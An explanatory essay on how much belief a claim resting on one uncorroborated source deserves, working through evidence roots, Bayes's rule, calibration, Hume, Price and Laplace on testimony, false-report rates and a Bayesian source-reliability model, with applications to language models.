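# How much a model should believe a claim that rests on a single uncorroborated source

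## What it means for a claim to rest on one source

A single-source claim is one for which all the known evidence goes back to one origin, such as one witness or one entry in a register. Large language models take in many such claims, because small facts about minor people and places often appear in only one document and much online text repeats other online text. The question of how much confidence such a claim deserves is older than AI, and tools for addressing it exist in both probability theory and the epistemology of testimony, the branch of philosophy that studies the beliefs people form from what others tell them.

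In one invented example, a small museum's web page gives an obscure painter's date of birth as 14 March 1848, and a search finds no other source for it. In another, a website announces that a well-known politician died today, and no other site has the story yet. Most people would copy the painter's date into their notes without much thought, but would wait before telling their friends about the politician. The instinct seems sound, but the number of sources can't justify it, because each claim has only one. The instinct also doesn't establish whether the museum's date is 80% or 99% likely to be right, or whether the report of the death is 5% or 60% likely to be true.

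### Reports, sources and evidence roots

In everyday use, "source" can mean the web page, the museum, the curator who wrote the text or the old book where the curator found the date. Three narrower terms separate these meanings. A *report* is one statement of a claim by one document, person or instrument. Its *source* is whoever or whatever makes the report. The *evidence root* is the original observation or record from which one or more reports derive. On the museum's page, the sentence with the date is a report and the museum is its source. The root might be a priest's 1848 entry in a parish register.

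Philosophers' usage is close to this. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells another something, in or out of a courtroom, and the basis of a belief is its "source or root". The term "report" is slightly broader and also covers thermometers and databases. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out in *The problem of dependency* that probabilistic treatments of evidence commonly handle people and measuring devices alike.

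A report's wording may not show how close it is to the original source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), a test of how AI research assistants handle the origins of what they read, reserves "testimony" for a report from a source that directly established the fact. It calls a report "hearsay" once it has passed through an intermediary who did not. The words "she told me" could describe either, so classifying the report requires finding out how she knew.

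A claim is single-source whenever all the known reports of it descend from one root, however many reports there are. Suppose that nine other sites pick up the story of the politician's death within the hour, all of them from the first website. There are now ten reports from ten sources, but still only one root. Jiao and colleagues give an invented example in which every available page names 1204 as the founding year of a place called Veramoor, and the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. A model that reads those pages and calls the date "widely documented" is treating copies of one claim as independent evidence. The date might be correct, but the pages provide almost no evidence for it because they all rely on a guess.

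News outlets often publish near-copies of the same report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that a near-duplicate detector linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. The paper treats this figure as a lower bound because the sample held only about 28% of the collection, and many of the matching articles lay outside it. One source can also generate many reports without any copying between outlets. Between January 2000 and September 2001, a US defence agency circulated almost 100 reports about Iraqi biological weapons from one defector, code-named Curveball. A later commission found that he had not been in Iraq at the time of an accident he said he had witnessed there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

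One report can also rest on two roots. The museum's page might draw on both the parish register and a midwife's logbook. (A letter in which the painter mentions the date would add less than it seems to, because people learn their birthdays from their parents, who probably also told the priest.) Pilditch and colleagues describe a mixed case in which two friends each predict a thunderstorm. If both merely heard the same radio forecast, their two reports have one root. If each also had reasons of their own, each report has two roots, one shared and one private, and a listener has to separate them to avoid counting the forecast twice. Publishers can record where a report came from. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a technical standard for describing where data come from, has a notation for stating that one report derives from another, and one of its worked examples ends in a merged file that derives from two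 earlier ones. When a page has no such record, readers have to trace its sources themselves.

A real case similar to the politician example shows what can happen when people count sources without checking where their information came from. On 8 January 2011 an attacker in Tucson shot the US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, and National Public Radio (NPR) announced in its 2:01 p.m. newscast that she had died. She was in surgery and survived. NPR's executive editor apologised the next day in *Editor's Note* (Meyer, 2011), explaining that the information had come from two different governmental sources, one of them in the county sheriff's department. The other was a congressional source, according to This Is Tucson, which lists CNN, Fox News and the New York Times among the outlets that briefly picked up the story. Alicia Shepard, NPR's ombudsman at the time, later told Poynter (2011) that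 both sources had only been repeating rumours, and that NPR had failed to ask either of them "How do you know that?"

Shepard was asking where the claim originated. A friend of Giffords, who was sitting outside the operating room with her mother, had a good answer that afternoon and phoned an NPR correspondent to say that Giffords was alive. MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011) reports that when the correspondent passed this on, NPR replied that it was sticking to its story that she had died because it had two sources. The Associated Press never reported the death. Its spokesman Paul Colford explained in a message that Poynter reproduced that the agency lacked confirmation from anyone with reason to know, such as first-hand knowledge.

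### Two routes into a model

A claim can enter a language model during training, which adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of text. If the museum's page is in that text, the date may leave a trace in the weights, as a tendency to complete a sentence about the painter's birth with that date rather than another. The weights don't store the page as a document that the model could reopen.

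The other route is the prompt, the text the model is given before it answers. A user may paste in a document, or a search tool may fetch the museum's page and add it. News of a death today can reach the model only this way, because its training ended before the event. The painter's date can come by either route, and if it came through training, it may have come from only one page. A fact that occurs exactly once in the training data, called a *singleton*, raises difficulties of its own.

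The main difference between the routes is that the model can inspect a source in the prompt. It can consider the page's address, date and author, and whether the page cites a register. With a search tool, it can also follow the citation and look for the original source. For a date learned in training, the model can do none of this without a new search. Its weights may hold some trace of where the date appeared, but it cannot check that trace against the page. It also has no list of the documents the date came from, so it cannot tell whether the date appeared on one page or on forty copies of it. However, text pasted into the prompt may lack an address or an author, and a model may disregard the details that are there.

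Experimenters try to keep the two routes, weights and prompt, separate. Jiao and colleagues invented all their people and places, and used a scenario only if a strong model reported no prior knowledge of it, so that a model could not answer from its weights instead of the pages it was given. In everyday use, a model combines the report in its prompt with background knowledge from its weights, such as how often politicians of that age die or whether the website has a history of hoaxes. Claims in a prompt can also enter the weights. Metales and colleagues study models that keep learning from the news, in which a judge reads reports in a prompt and decides which claims the model should learn. Once a claim is in the weights, nobody can inspect its source.

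### Credence and Bayes's rule

A degree of belief is usually called a *credence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the idea that beliefs have different strengths central to the field. A credence is a probability between 0 and 1, and a person's credences across a full set of competing possibilities should sum to 1. When new evidence rules out some possibilities, the person redistributes credence over the rest, a step the entry calls conditionalization. Whether a language model has beliefs is disputed, but for practical purposes its credence is either the probability it states or the probability it assigns to an answer, and these two can differ.

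Bayes's theorem gives the size of the change. In the form that Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, uses, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, it reads:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left side is the credence H deserves once E is in. P(H) is the credence it had before, and P(E|H) is how probable the evidence is if H is true. The term P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence, is often hard to estimate. It drops out if one writes the same formula for "not H" and divides one line by the other:

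P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a credence of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the report is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader wants to know only whether the painter was born before 1850, and puts the chance at 25% based on the style of the earliest pictures. The reader then finds the museum's page, which gives 1848. Assume the museum would publish a date before 1850 with 90% probability if the painter was born before 1850, and with 10% probability if not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 3 by 9 gives 3 to 1, which is a credence of 75%. If the museum were equally likely to publish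 such a date either way, the ratio would be 1 and the reader's credence would stay at 25%.

The evidence root also matters to this calculation. If another page with a ratio of 9 gave the same date, the reader could multiply again and reach 27 to 1, but only if the two reports were conditionally independent, meaning that for someone who already knew whether the date was right, seeing one report would not help predict the other. A page that automatically reproduces the museum's text would carry the date whether it was right or wrong, so its additional ratio is 1. All these inputs are assumptions, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that the formalism gives useful guidance only to the extent that the model someone builds with it fits the situation.

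### Calibration and the Brier score

Checking a credence of 75% takes many claims, because a single claim, such as that this painter was born before 1850, is either true or false. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a person or model is and how often they are right. Of all the claims that a well-calibrated person or model holds at 75%, three in four are true.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score for weather forecasts that was meant to give forecasters no reason to state anything but their honest opinion. For a yes-or-no claim, the common modern form of the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. A claim stated at 75% scores 0.0625 if true and 0.5625 if false.

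Under this rule, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting their probabilities honestly. If the claim has probability p of being true and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p. Brier wrote that a forecaster who hopes to beat the system with nothing but zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". With p at 0.75, claiming certainty gives an expected score of 0.25, while stating 75% gives 0.1875.

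A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Brier gave an example of ten actual forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. Someone who had forecast a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.21. The actual forecasts had a better score, just under 0.10, because they were generally higher when it rained than when it didn't. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are 0.42 and 0.19.) Similarly, a model that gave every single-source claim a credence of 85% might be calibrated overall, even though it gave the painter's birthday and the politician's death the same credence.

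### What to believe, how firmly, and what to say

Three questions about a single-source claim are often confused. One is what to believe, meaning which answer to accept, if any. For the painter, no other single date is nearly as likely as 14 March 1848, so it may be the best available answer even at a credence of 40%, which makes it more likely wrong than right.

Credence is how firmly one believes a claim, and a high credence doesn't fully settle whether to accept it. For example, an editor might have 99% credence in each of the 1,000 dates in a reference book. The editor accepts every date but also expects about ten to be wrong. If the editor's rule is to accept any claim with a credence of at least 99%, they will believe each date while disbelieving that all of them are correct.

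What to say also depends on the listener and the consequences of a mistake. A credence of 95% might be enough for a pub quiz but far too low for publishing an obituary. Besides stating the claim or keeping quiet, a model can attribute it to its source. "The museum's website gives 14 March 1848" is true even if the date is wrong, and it tells the listener where to check. Jiao and colleagues tie the choice of words to the kind of evidence. In their scheme, direct or verified evidence permits a flat assertion, a first-hand report permits attribution to whoever made it, and a relayed or unverified report permits only a hedged statement. They present this as a convention for their own task.

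When a model calls Veramoor's founding date "widely documented", it may have picked the best available answer but still have too high a credence in it, or its credence may be reasonable and its wording too strong. An experimenter can't tell which from the sentence alone, and to find out has to get a probability from the model as well as an answer.

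## How far one report should move belief

The philosopher David Hume gave the best-known answer in 1748, in an essay on reports of miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. When someone says that a dead man has come back to life, Hume asks whether it would be more surprising for this to have happened or for the witness to be lying or mistaken. He writes that he will "always reject the greater miracle". His general maxim is that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

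Hume's maxim works well in some cases that don't involve miracles. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, applies it to a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is right 99.9% of the time, for healthy and affected people alike. A wrong result (1 in 1,000) is much less surprising than the condition, so the maxim correctly implies that a positive result shouldn't convince anyone. In a population of a billion, 999 people with the condition and 999,999 without it would test positive, so a positive result is right about one time in 1,002. Some years before Bayes's theorem was published, Hume had recognized that an event's rarity affects how far to trust a report of it.

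Hume's maxim is ambiguous about what "false" means. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), takes it to refer to the probability that the testimony is false once one has heard it and weighed all the evidence. The maxim is then true but empty, because it only advises believing a report when it is more likely true than not. If "false" instead refers to how often witnesses of this kind are wrong in general, the maxim has real content, but lotteries show that it is mistaken.

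### The reply from lotteries

Richard Price, the minister who arranged the posthumous publication of Bayes's essay, answered Hume in a 1767 dissertation that Earman reprints. Price pointed out that any particular lottery result is extremely improbable, yet people rightly believe even an ordinary report of it. In his view, an event's improbability doesn't by itself make a witness less accurate. For example, a clerk can copy down a winning number just as easily however unlikely it was to win.

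In Millican's modern version, a newspaper reports the winner of a weekly lottery with 1,000 tickets, and a clerk gets the number right 99% of the time. The holder of ticket 718, on reading that 718 has won, should be 99% confident that the report is true. By Hume's maxim, though, the holder should not believe it, because the newspaper's error rate (1%) is ten times the chance that 718 would win (0.1%).

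Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his treatise on probability, worked out the general case. A simplified version runs as follows. A question has n possible answers, all equally likely at the start. A source gives the right answer with probability r, whichever answer that is, and when it errs it is equally likely to give any of the n − 1 wrong ones. The source now reports answer A. This could have happened in two ways:

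- A is true and the source reports it: (1/n) × r = r/n
- A is false and the source reports it anyway: ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − r) × 1/(n − 1) = (1 − r)/n

The credence in A is the first of these divided by their sum:

(r/n) / (r/n + (1 − r)/n) = r

The number of possible answers, n, does not affect the result. A larger n makes A less likely beforehand, but it also makes a mistaken source less likely to name A, and the two effects cancel exactly.

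Suppose the painter could have been born on any day in a forty-year span (14,610 days), and the museum gets 95% of its birth dates right. Before anyone looks at the page, the odds on 14 March 1848 are 1 to 14,609. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.05/14,609, or about 278,000. Multiplying the two gives odds of 19 to 1, so one ordinary web page, without a second source, has raised the credence from less than 1 in 14,000 to 95%.

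Price thought that this held for improbable events in general. He imagined a witness who is right nine times in ten and reports that someone picked a black ball in the dark, and he claimed that the report would deserve the same trust whether the heap held 33 black balls in a hundred or only one. But with one black ball in a hundred, the chance that the report is true is only one in twelve. Laplace has a similar example with 999 black balls and one white one. If the same witness says that the white ball came out, the chance that it did is 9 in 1,008, or less than 1%. If the witness instead reports that number 79 came out of an urn of 1,000 numbers, the chance that it did is 90%. The two events are equally unlikely and the witness is equally reliable, but a witness who misreports a black ball can only say "white", while a witness who misreports a number has 999 wrong numbers to choose from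 and will seldom choose 79.

Even when there are many possible answers, the result depends on them being about equally likely. Millican describes a daily draw with four outcomes, each a hundred times rarer than the one before, and a newspaper that reports the right outcome 97% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. A report of the most common outcome is almost certainly true, a report of the next is true about 49% of the time, and a report of the rarest is true less than once in 10,000 times.

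Earman partly agrees with Hume. In cases like the urn with one white ball, any witness who is capable of error could tell a story so improbable that nobody should believe it on that witness's word. But a sufficiently accurate witness could make any event credible, as long as it has some chance of happening.

### When errors pile up on one answer

Laplace warned that his formula stops working if some tickets look more like the winning one than others do, or if the witness has a motive for naming a particular ticket. Both problems affect dates of birth.

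Some databases require a day and a month even when the record gives only a year, and the person filling in the form may enter 1 January. Suppose everyone agrees that a painter was born in 1848, but not on the day. A museum gets the day right on 95% of its pages, and half of its wrong days are 1 January. If the page says 14 March, a model should be about 97% confident in that date, slightly more than the museum's average accuracy, because the museum rarely gives that day by mistake. If the page says 1 January, the model should be only about 9% confident.

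Evidence that a source has confused two people can lower belief even more. Suppose a reader has accepted a museum's date of birth for a painter, 14 March 1848, and then finds another painter of the same name who was born that day. The two could share a date of birth, but if the museum mixes up namesakes on even one page in a hundred, a mix-up is much more likely. If the first painter could have been born on any day in a forty-year span, the reader's credence in the museum's date falls below 1%.

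Not every common mistake has this effect. If the museum's wrong dates are all dates of baptism, no date gets more than its share of errors, and the credence in 14 March stays at 95%. The other 5% goes almost entirely to the days and weeks just before it.

Laplace also calculated the effect of motive, in a popular essay of 1814. Suppose the witness who announces number 79 has placed a large bet on it, and would name it one time in nine when lying. Credence that 79 was drawn then drops from 90% to 7.5%. Price had made the same point without the arithmetic. Friends who have bet that a certain number will come up first will doubt a report of that number from a man who knows about the bet, but will believe it from a stranger who doesn't.

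Price also noticed that people would readily believe that ticket 1500 came first in a lottery but hesitate over ticket 1, though both are equally likely. The hesitation is reasonable if people who invent results prefer striking ones. Poisson observed in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (English translation, 2019) that outcomes such as thirty balls all of one colour astonish people and lead them to look for a special cause. When they know the outcome only from a report, that cause may be the person who reported it.

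### The death report, worked twice

Suppose the politician has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on any given day, or about 3.6% a year. A website reports that the politician died today.

One approach is to treat the report as a yes/no answer from a source that is right 95% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 19 gives a credence of about 0.2% in the report, so the reader should assume that the politician is alive.

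The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes an absurd error rate. A site that was wrong about this question 5% of the time would falsely announce this one politician's death about eighteen times a year. Perhaps 95% of the site's statements are accurate, but the calculation should use the *false-report rate*, which is how often the site would report this death on a day when the politician hadn't died.

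Now suppose the site would report the death with probability 0.9 if it had happened, and would falsely report it on one in 100,000 days when it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.00001 = 90,000. The odds become 90,000 to 9,999, or about 9 to 1, and the credence is 90%.

One day in 100,000 is the rate of false reports for one politician. At that rate, a site that covered 1,000 public figures with the same risk of dying would falsely report a death about every hundred days. In a year it would announce about 33 real deaths and three or four false ones, and the 90% is the share of its death reports that are true.

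Only the false-report rate changes in the table. The prior stays at 1 in 10,000, and the chance of reporting a real death stays at 0.9.

| False-report rate, per day | Likelihood ratio | Credence in the death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 99% |

The chance that the site would report a real death matters much less. If it would report only half of real deaths, the 90% becomes 83%. General reliability can be misleading, because a site that never reported any deaths would be right on 9,999 days out of 10,000 about whether this politician had died. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, likewise warns against confusing the chance that a witness leaves out something that happened with the chance that the witness reports something that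 didn't.

Millican reformulates Hume's maxim using this rate. In his version, testimony can raise the probability of an improbable event above 50% only if the probability of a false report, given that the event didn't happen, is lower than the event's prior probability. The table fits this, since the credence passes 50% when the false-report rate drops a little below the death's prior probability of 1 in 10,000.

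The false-report rate also explains why the painter's date seems so much safer than the politician's death. The museum gets one birth date in twenty wrong, but its chance of wrongly giving 14 March 1848 in particular is only about 1 in 292,000, because there are so many other wrong dates it could give. That chance would be low even if the museum were careless. There is only one way to report falsely that a certain politician died today, so the website's false-report rate is low only if its staff check their stories.

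People also have more reason to invent a famous person's death than an obscure painter's birthday, because a fake death report brings attention and hardly anyone gains from a made-up birthday. Hume's essay discusses how people love surprise and wonder and enjoy passing on stories that cause them. Price, who disagreed with Hume about much else, accepted that a marvellous story tempts people to deceive.

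### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

This slogan is a popular version of Hume's maxim, but the idea is older than his essay. Earman quotes the religious sceptic Peter Annet, who wrote a few years before Hume's essay that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof". Earman considers the idea a platitude that Hume's opponents also accepted. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) calls the phrase "dangerously poorly-defined", and the lottery example shows why.

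The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is false if "extraordinary evidence" means evidence of an unusual kind, such as a crowd of witnesses or a panel of experts. According to *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain*, the Christian apologist William Lane Craig argues against the slogan by saying that it takes very little to convince people of last night's winning lottery numbers, however improbable those numbers were.

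The slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence holds if "extraordinary" evidence means evidence with a large likelihood ratio. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, describes a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. A beep has a likelihood ratio of 4, which leaves a ticket with about one chance in 33 million of being the winner. If a newspaper reports the result of the same lottery correctly 99% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, its report has a ratio of about 13 billion, which makes it extraordinary evidence even though newspaper reports are familiar and easy to get.

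So Craig's example shows that improbable claims don't need special evidence, but it doesn't show that they need no more support than probable ones. Raising the probability of the politician's death from 1 in 10,000 to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of about 90,000, and starting from one in a million would take a ratio a hundred times larger. A single report can meet either requirement if its false-report rate is low enough.

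### What a single reliability number leaves out

Giving each witness a single number is an old habit. An anonymous paper of 1699, also in Earman's collection, rates reporters by their integrity and ability and expresses the result as a fraction of certainty. If a reporter who deserves five-sixths of certainty brings news of a £1,200 windfall, the news is worth £1,000. The calculation leaves out how likely the windfall was before the report.

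In the 1780s the French mathematician Condorcet used a formula that does. With p for the prior probability of the event and t for the probability that the witness tells the truth, the credence after the testimony is:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)(1 − t))

This is the yes/no calculation that gave the politician's death a probability of 0.2%. For Millican's lottery, where p is 0.001 and t is 0.99, it gives 9% instead of 99%. The formula wrongly uses the witness's overall error rate, 1 − t, in place of the false-report rate, and in a lottery with 1,000 tickets the overall error rate is 999 times the false-report rate.

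The Victorian logician John Venn raised a more basic objection in *The Logic of Chance*, where he doubted that a witness has a fixed rate of truth-telling the way a die has a fixed rate of sixes. People judge a statement by its circumstances, including who is speaking, what about and with what motive, and an average over everything the witness has ever said hides these details. Price had made a similar point against Hume a century earlier: "One action, or one conversation with a man, may convince us of his integrity".

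An example in McGrew's *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* shows how much the circumstances can matter. The philosopher Robert Fogelin had described a man called Henry who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities, and took Henry's loss of credibility as proof that a low prior alone can make testimony unbelievable. McGrew instead attributes the loss to the number of stories, each about an event that would have happened independently of the others. If each meeting had one chance in 1,000, three of them would have one chance in a billion, but a man who makes up one such story might easily make up three. McGrew compares this to one person claiming several lottery wins.

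These are good objections to using one number for everything a witness says, but not to Bayes's theorem. The likelihoods in the theorem are probabilities of this report in these circumstances, so they can include whatever a sensible reader would notice. In the example of the politician's death, the odds were 9 to 1. If the report names the hospital, and half of true death reports do so but only one false report in twenty does, the odds rise tenfold and the credence reaches 99%. If instead the web address imitates a broadcaster's, and that is so for one true report in 1,000 but half of the false ones, the credence falls below 2%.

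The numbers are hard to find. Laplace admitted that it would be very hard to get such particulars into a formula, and nobody has counted how often this website, using this sort of wording, has falsely reported a politician's death. A reader has to estimate the rate from similar sites and stories, and people can disagree about which are similar. Earman runs into the same problem with miracles. Religious enthusiasts as a group may often be deceived, but witnesses who think that faith shouldn't rest on miracles, and who try to weed out false ones, may rarely be deceived. In the politician's case, a reader who settles on a false-report rate of 1 in 5,000 should have a credence of 31%, while a reader who agrees about everything else but settles on 1 in 100,000 should have a credence of 90%.

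## Trusting a source whose reliability is unknown

The museum's 5% error rate and the news website's false-report rate were both assumptions. A reader or language model usually has no such figures for an unfamiliar page.

Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about when a hearer may believe a speaker whose reliability is unknown. *Anti-reductionists* hold that a hearer may believe a stranger unless there is some reason for doubt. *Reductionists* hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to trust the speaker, ultimately based on perception, memory and inference. The names come from the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who sided with the anti-reductionists.

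### The case for trusting by default

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the anti-reductionist position as a default rule. Under normal conditions, a hearer is right to accept what a speaker asserts unless the hearer has a special reason to object, and the hearer has no duty to look for one. For example, someone who asks a stranger the way to a petrol station and hears that it is round the next corner on the right turns right without checking.

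The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave an early argument for this view in 1764. It can be set out in three steps:

1. Young children believe what adults tell them before they have any experience of how often adults are right.
2. They are right to do so, because they could learn very little otherwise.
3. So a person can properly believe a report without evidence that the speaker is reliable.

Reid also pointed out that small children are the most trusting people, whereas if trust came from experience, they would be the least trusting and grow more trusting with age. He concluded that people are born with a disposition to believe others, which experience then restrains.

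Two later arguments don't depend on childhood. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that reports can't be mostly false in any community whose language outsiders can understand. Outsiders learn that a word means "tree" by noticing that speakers use it when a tree is there, which would be impossible if speakers mostly used it when there was no tree. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational beings generally present things as true because they are true. He concluded that a hearer is entitled to accept an intelligible message unless there are stronger reasons not to.

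The main objection to trusting speakers by default is that they can lie. A chair can't decide to mislead anyone, so beliefs based on testimony seem to need more support than beliefs based on sight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Green points out that people can also deceive the senses, for instance with fake objects, yet nobody thinks we must prove that furniture is genuine before believing in it. Graham argues that the objection also counts against those who make it. If free will made speakers unpredictable, even a long record of honesty would be no reason to expect honesty today. If speakers are predictable, a hearer's default trust can be as safe as trust in the senses.

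These replies address only the possibility of lying, but a credence depends on how often people lie. Coady's argument has a similar gap. Even if most of what people say must be true, most death announcements on unknown websites could still be false.

### The case for demanding reasons

Hume, whose maxim about miracles came up earlier, also gave the classic argument on the other side:

1. Nothing in a report guarantees that it is true.
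2. A hearer's only ground for expecting reports to match the facts is having observed that they usually do.
3. So a hearer is justified in believing a report only if experience shows that such speakers are usually right about such matters.

A reader who followed this argument would accept the painter's date because museums have usually been right about dates of birth in the past.

Hardly anyone has the experience that Hume's argument requires. Coady observed that many people have never seen a baby born and most have never checked the world's geography for themselves. They could compare one report with another, but that would rely on testimony, which is what they were trying to justify. Few philosophers today defend Hume's view in anything like its full form, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

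In her 1994 paper "Against Gullibility", Elizabeth Fricker replies that a hearer need not justify trust in testimony as a whole, but should assess the particular speaker and watch for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. A hearer can often do this even without being able to check the claim itself. For example, a reader who can't get to the parish register can still see that the page belongs to a real museum with a collection of the painter's work.

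Goldberg and Henderson responded that people who trust by default can also stay alert to warning signs. The two sides may then disagree only about what to call the view, except in cases where there are no signs either way. Jennifer Lackey gives an example in which an alien drops what looks like a diary in English about events on its home planet. The finder has no reason to think the language is English or that the diary isn't ironic, so Lackey considers the finder unjustified in believing it. Green compares the finder to someone suddenly transported to a strange place who sees objects through what looks like a window. It might be a television screen, but if this person may still believe what they see, it isn't clear why the finder may not believe the diary.

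A language model given an unsigned passage of text is in a similar position to a person who finds one, except that the model's training covers far more text than any human could read, so it may have learned which kinds of page tend to be right. But Hume wanted people to check reports against what they had observed, and a model trained on text has mostly compared reports with other reports.

The two sides can agree about many ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy focuses its default rule on simple matters where the speaker has little or no motive to deceive, such as directions, sports scores and historical facts. The painter's date of birth fits this description. The politician's death is also a simple claim, but people have motives to invent it. The default rule also concerns whether to accept a claim outright, so a reader who wants a credence has to put a number on their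 trust in the source.

### A model of one report from an unknown source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a way of doing this in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). As Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, describe it, the basic model has two kinds of source. A reliable source reports the truth. An unreliable source's report has no connection with the truth, as if the source had tossed a coin. The hearer doesn't know which kind this source is. The calculation needs three numbers:

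- *h* is the probability of the claim before the report.
- *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the probability that the source is reliable.
- *a* is the probability that an unreliable source would make this report anyway, whether or not the claim is true.

The report can come about in three ways. The claim may be true and the source reliable, which has probability hρ. The claim may be true and the source unreliable but lucky, which has probability h(1 − ρ)a. Or the claim may be false and the source unreliable, which has probability (1 − h)(1 − ρ)a. The credence in the claim after the report is the sum of the two cases in which the claim is true, divided by the sum of all three:

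h(ρ + (1 − ρ)a) / (hρ + (1 − ρ)a)

The same report also changes the hearer's trust in the source. The source is reliable in only one of the three cases, so the new probability that it is reliable is:

hρ / (hρ + (1 − ρ)a)

This is higher than ρ only if h is greater than a. A reliable source makes the report whenever the claim is true, so with probability h, while an unreliable one makes it with probability a. The report is therefore evidence of reliability only if a reliable source was more likely than an unreliable one to make it.

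The table shows the results when the hearer thinks the source is as likely to be reliable as not (ρ = 0.5) and a = 0.1.

| Claim's prior probability (h) | Credence in the claim after the report | Probability that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The report multiplies the odds on the claim by 11 in every row, but its effect on trust in the source varies widely. For example, if 2,000 separate claims, each with a prior probability of 1%, are split evenly between reliable and unreliable sources, the reliable sources confirm the 10 true claims in their half. The unreliable sources confirm 100 claims in theirs, of which only one is true. Of the 110 reports, 11 are true and 10 come from reliable sources. A hearer who receives one of these reports should therefore raise their belief in the claim from 1% to 10% and lower their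 trust in the source from 50% to 9%.

An unreliable page that picks a painter's date of birth at random from a forty-year span has a 1 in 14,610 chance of naming 14 March 1848. That is also the date's prior probability, so h equals a, and seeing the date doesn't change how much a reader should trust the page. The reader's credence in the date should then be almost exactly ρ, much as in Laplace's lottery. If the reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the museum's dates are reliable, they should be about 80% confident in this one.

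The result is different for the death report. Suppose a reader gives the website a 90% chance of being reliable and thinks an unreliable site would announce this politician's death on one day in 1,000. The prior probability of the death is 1 in 10,000, so h is ten times smaller than a. After the report, the reader's trust in the site should fall from 90% to 47%, and their credence in the death should also be about 47%. If they had initially given the site only a 50% chance of being reliable, their credence in the death would be 9%. In this model the false-report rate is (1 − ρ)a, so it depends on both how likely the site is to be unreliable and how likely an unreliable site is to make this report.

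Lost trust carries over to the source's other reports. Suppose the source in the table's bottom row now reports something unrelated with a prior probability of 50%. The hearer's credence in that claim rises to only 67%, whereas it would have reached 92% if this had been the source's first report. A source can also gain trust by reporting things that turn out to be plausible, but only if an unreliable source would have been less likely to report them. A page that correctly gives Paris as the capital of France gains almost no trust, because nearly any page would do the same.

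### Do people revise trust this way?

Madsen and colleagues tested the model's predictions on 100 people. Participants read that the UK stock market had historically faced a 5% chance of crashing within any six months. They still put the chance of a crash in the next six months at 32% on average, and rated the reliability of economists at 60%. After reading that an economist was completely certain of a crash, they thought a crash was more likely but trusted the economist less, as the model predicts for an unlikely claim.

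Trust recovered when two more economists agreed with the first. Participants even raised their rating of the first economist, who had said nothing further. Learning that all three had studied at the same school lowered trust again, especially if the school had a bad reputation. In another scenario, trust in biologists rose slightly after they predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow, which participants already thought 81% likely. A second experiment with another 100 people also found that trust in the economist fell at first and then recovered.

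These results support the direction of the changes but not their size. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) used the same two scenarios in an earlier study, *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, and note that they didn't ask participants for a value of a. The book's example sets a at 0.9 and the probability of the claim at 30%, and a single report then halves trust in the source from 50% to 25%. With a at 0.1, the same report would have raised trust. The two scenarios also differ in more than probability, since an economist who is completely certain about the stock market might sound foolish even to someone who expects a crash.

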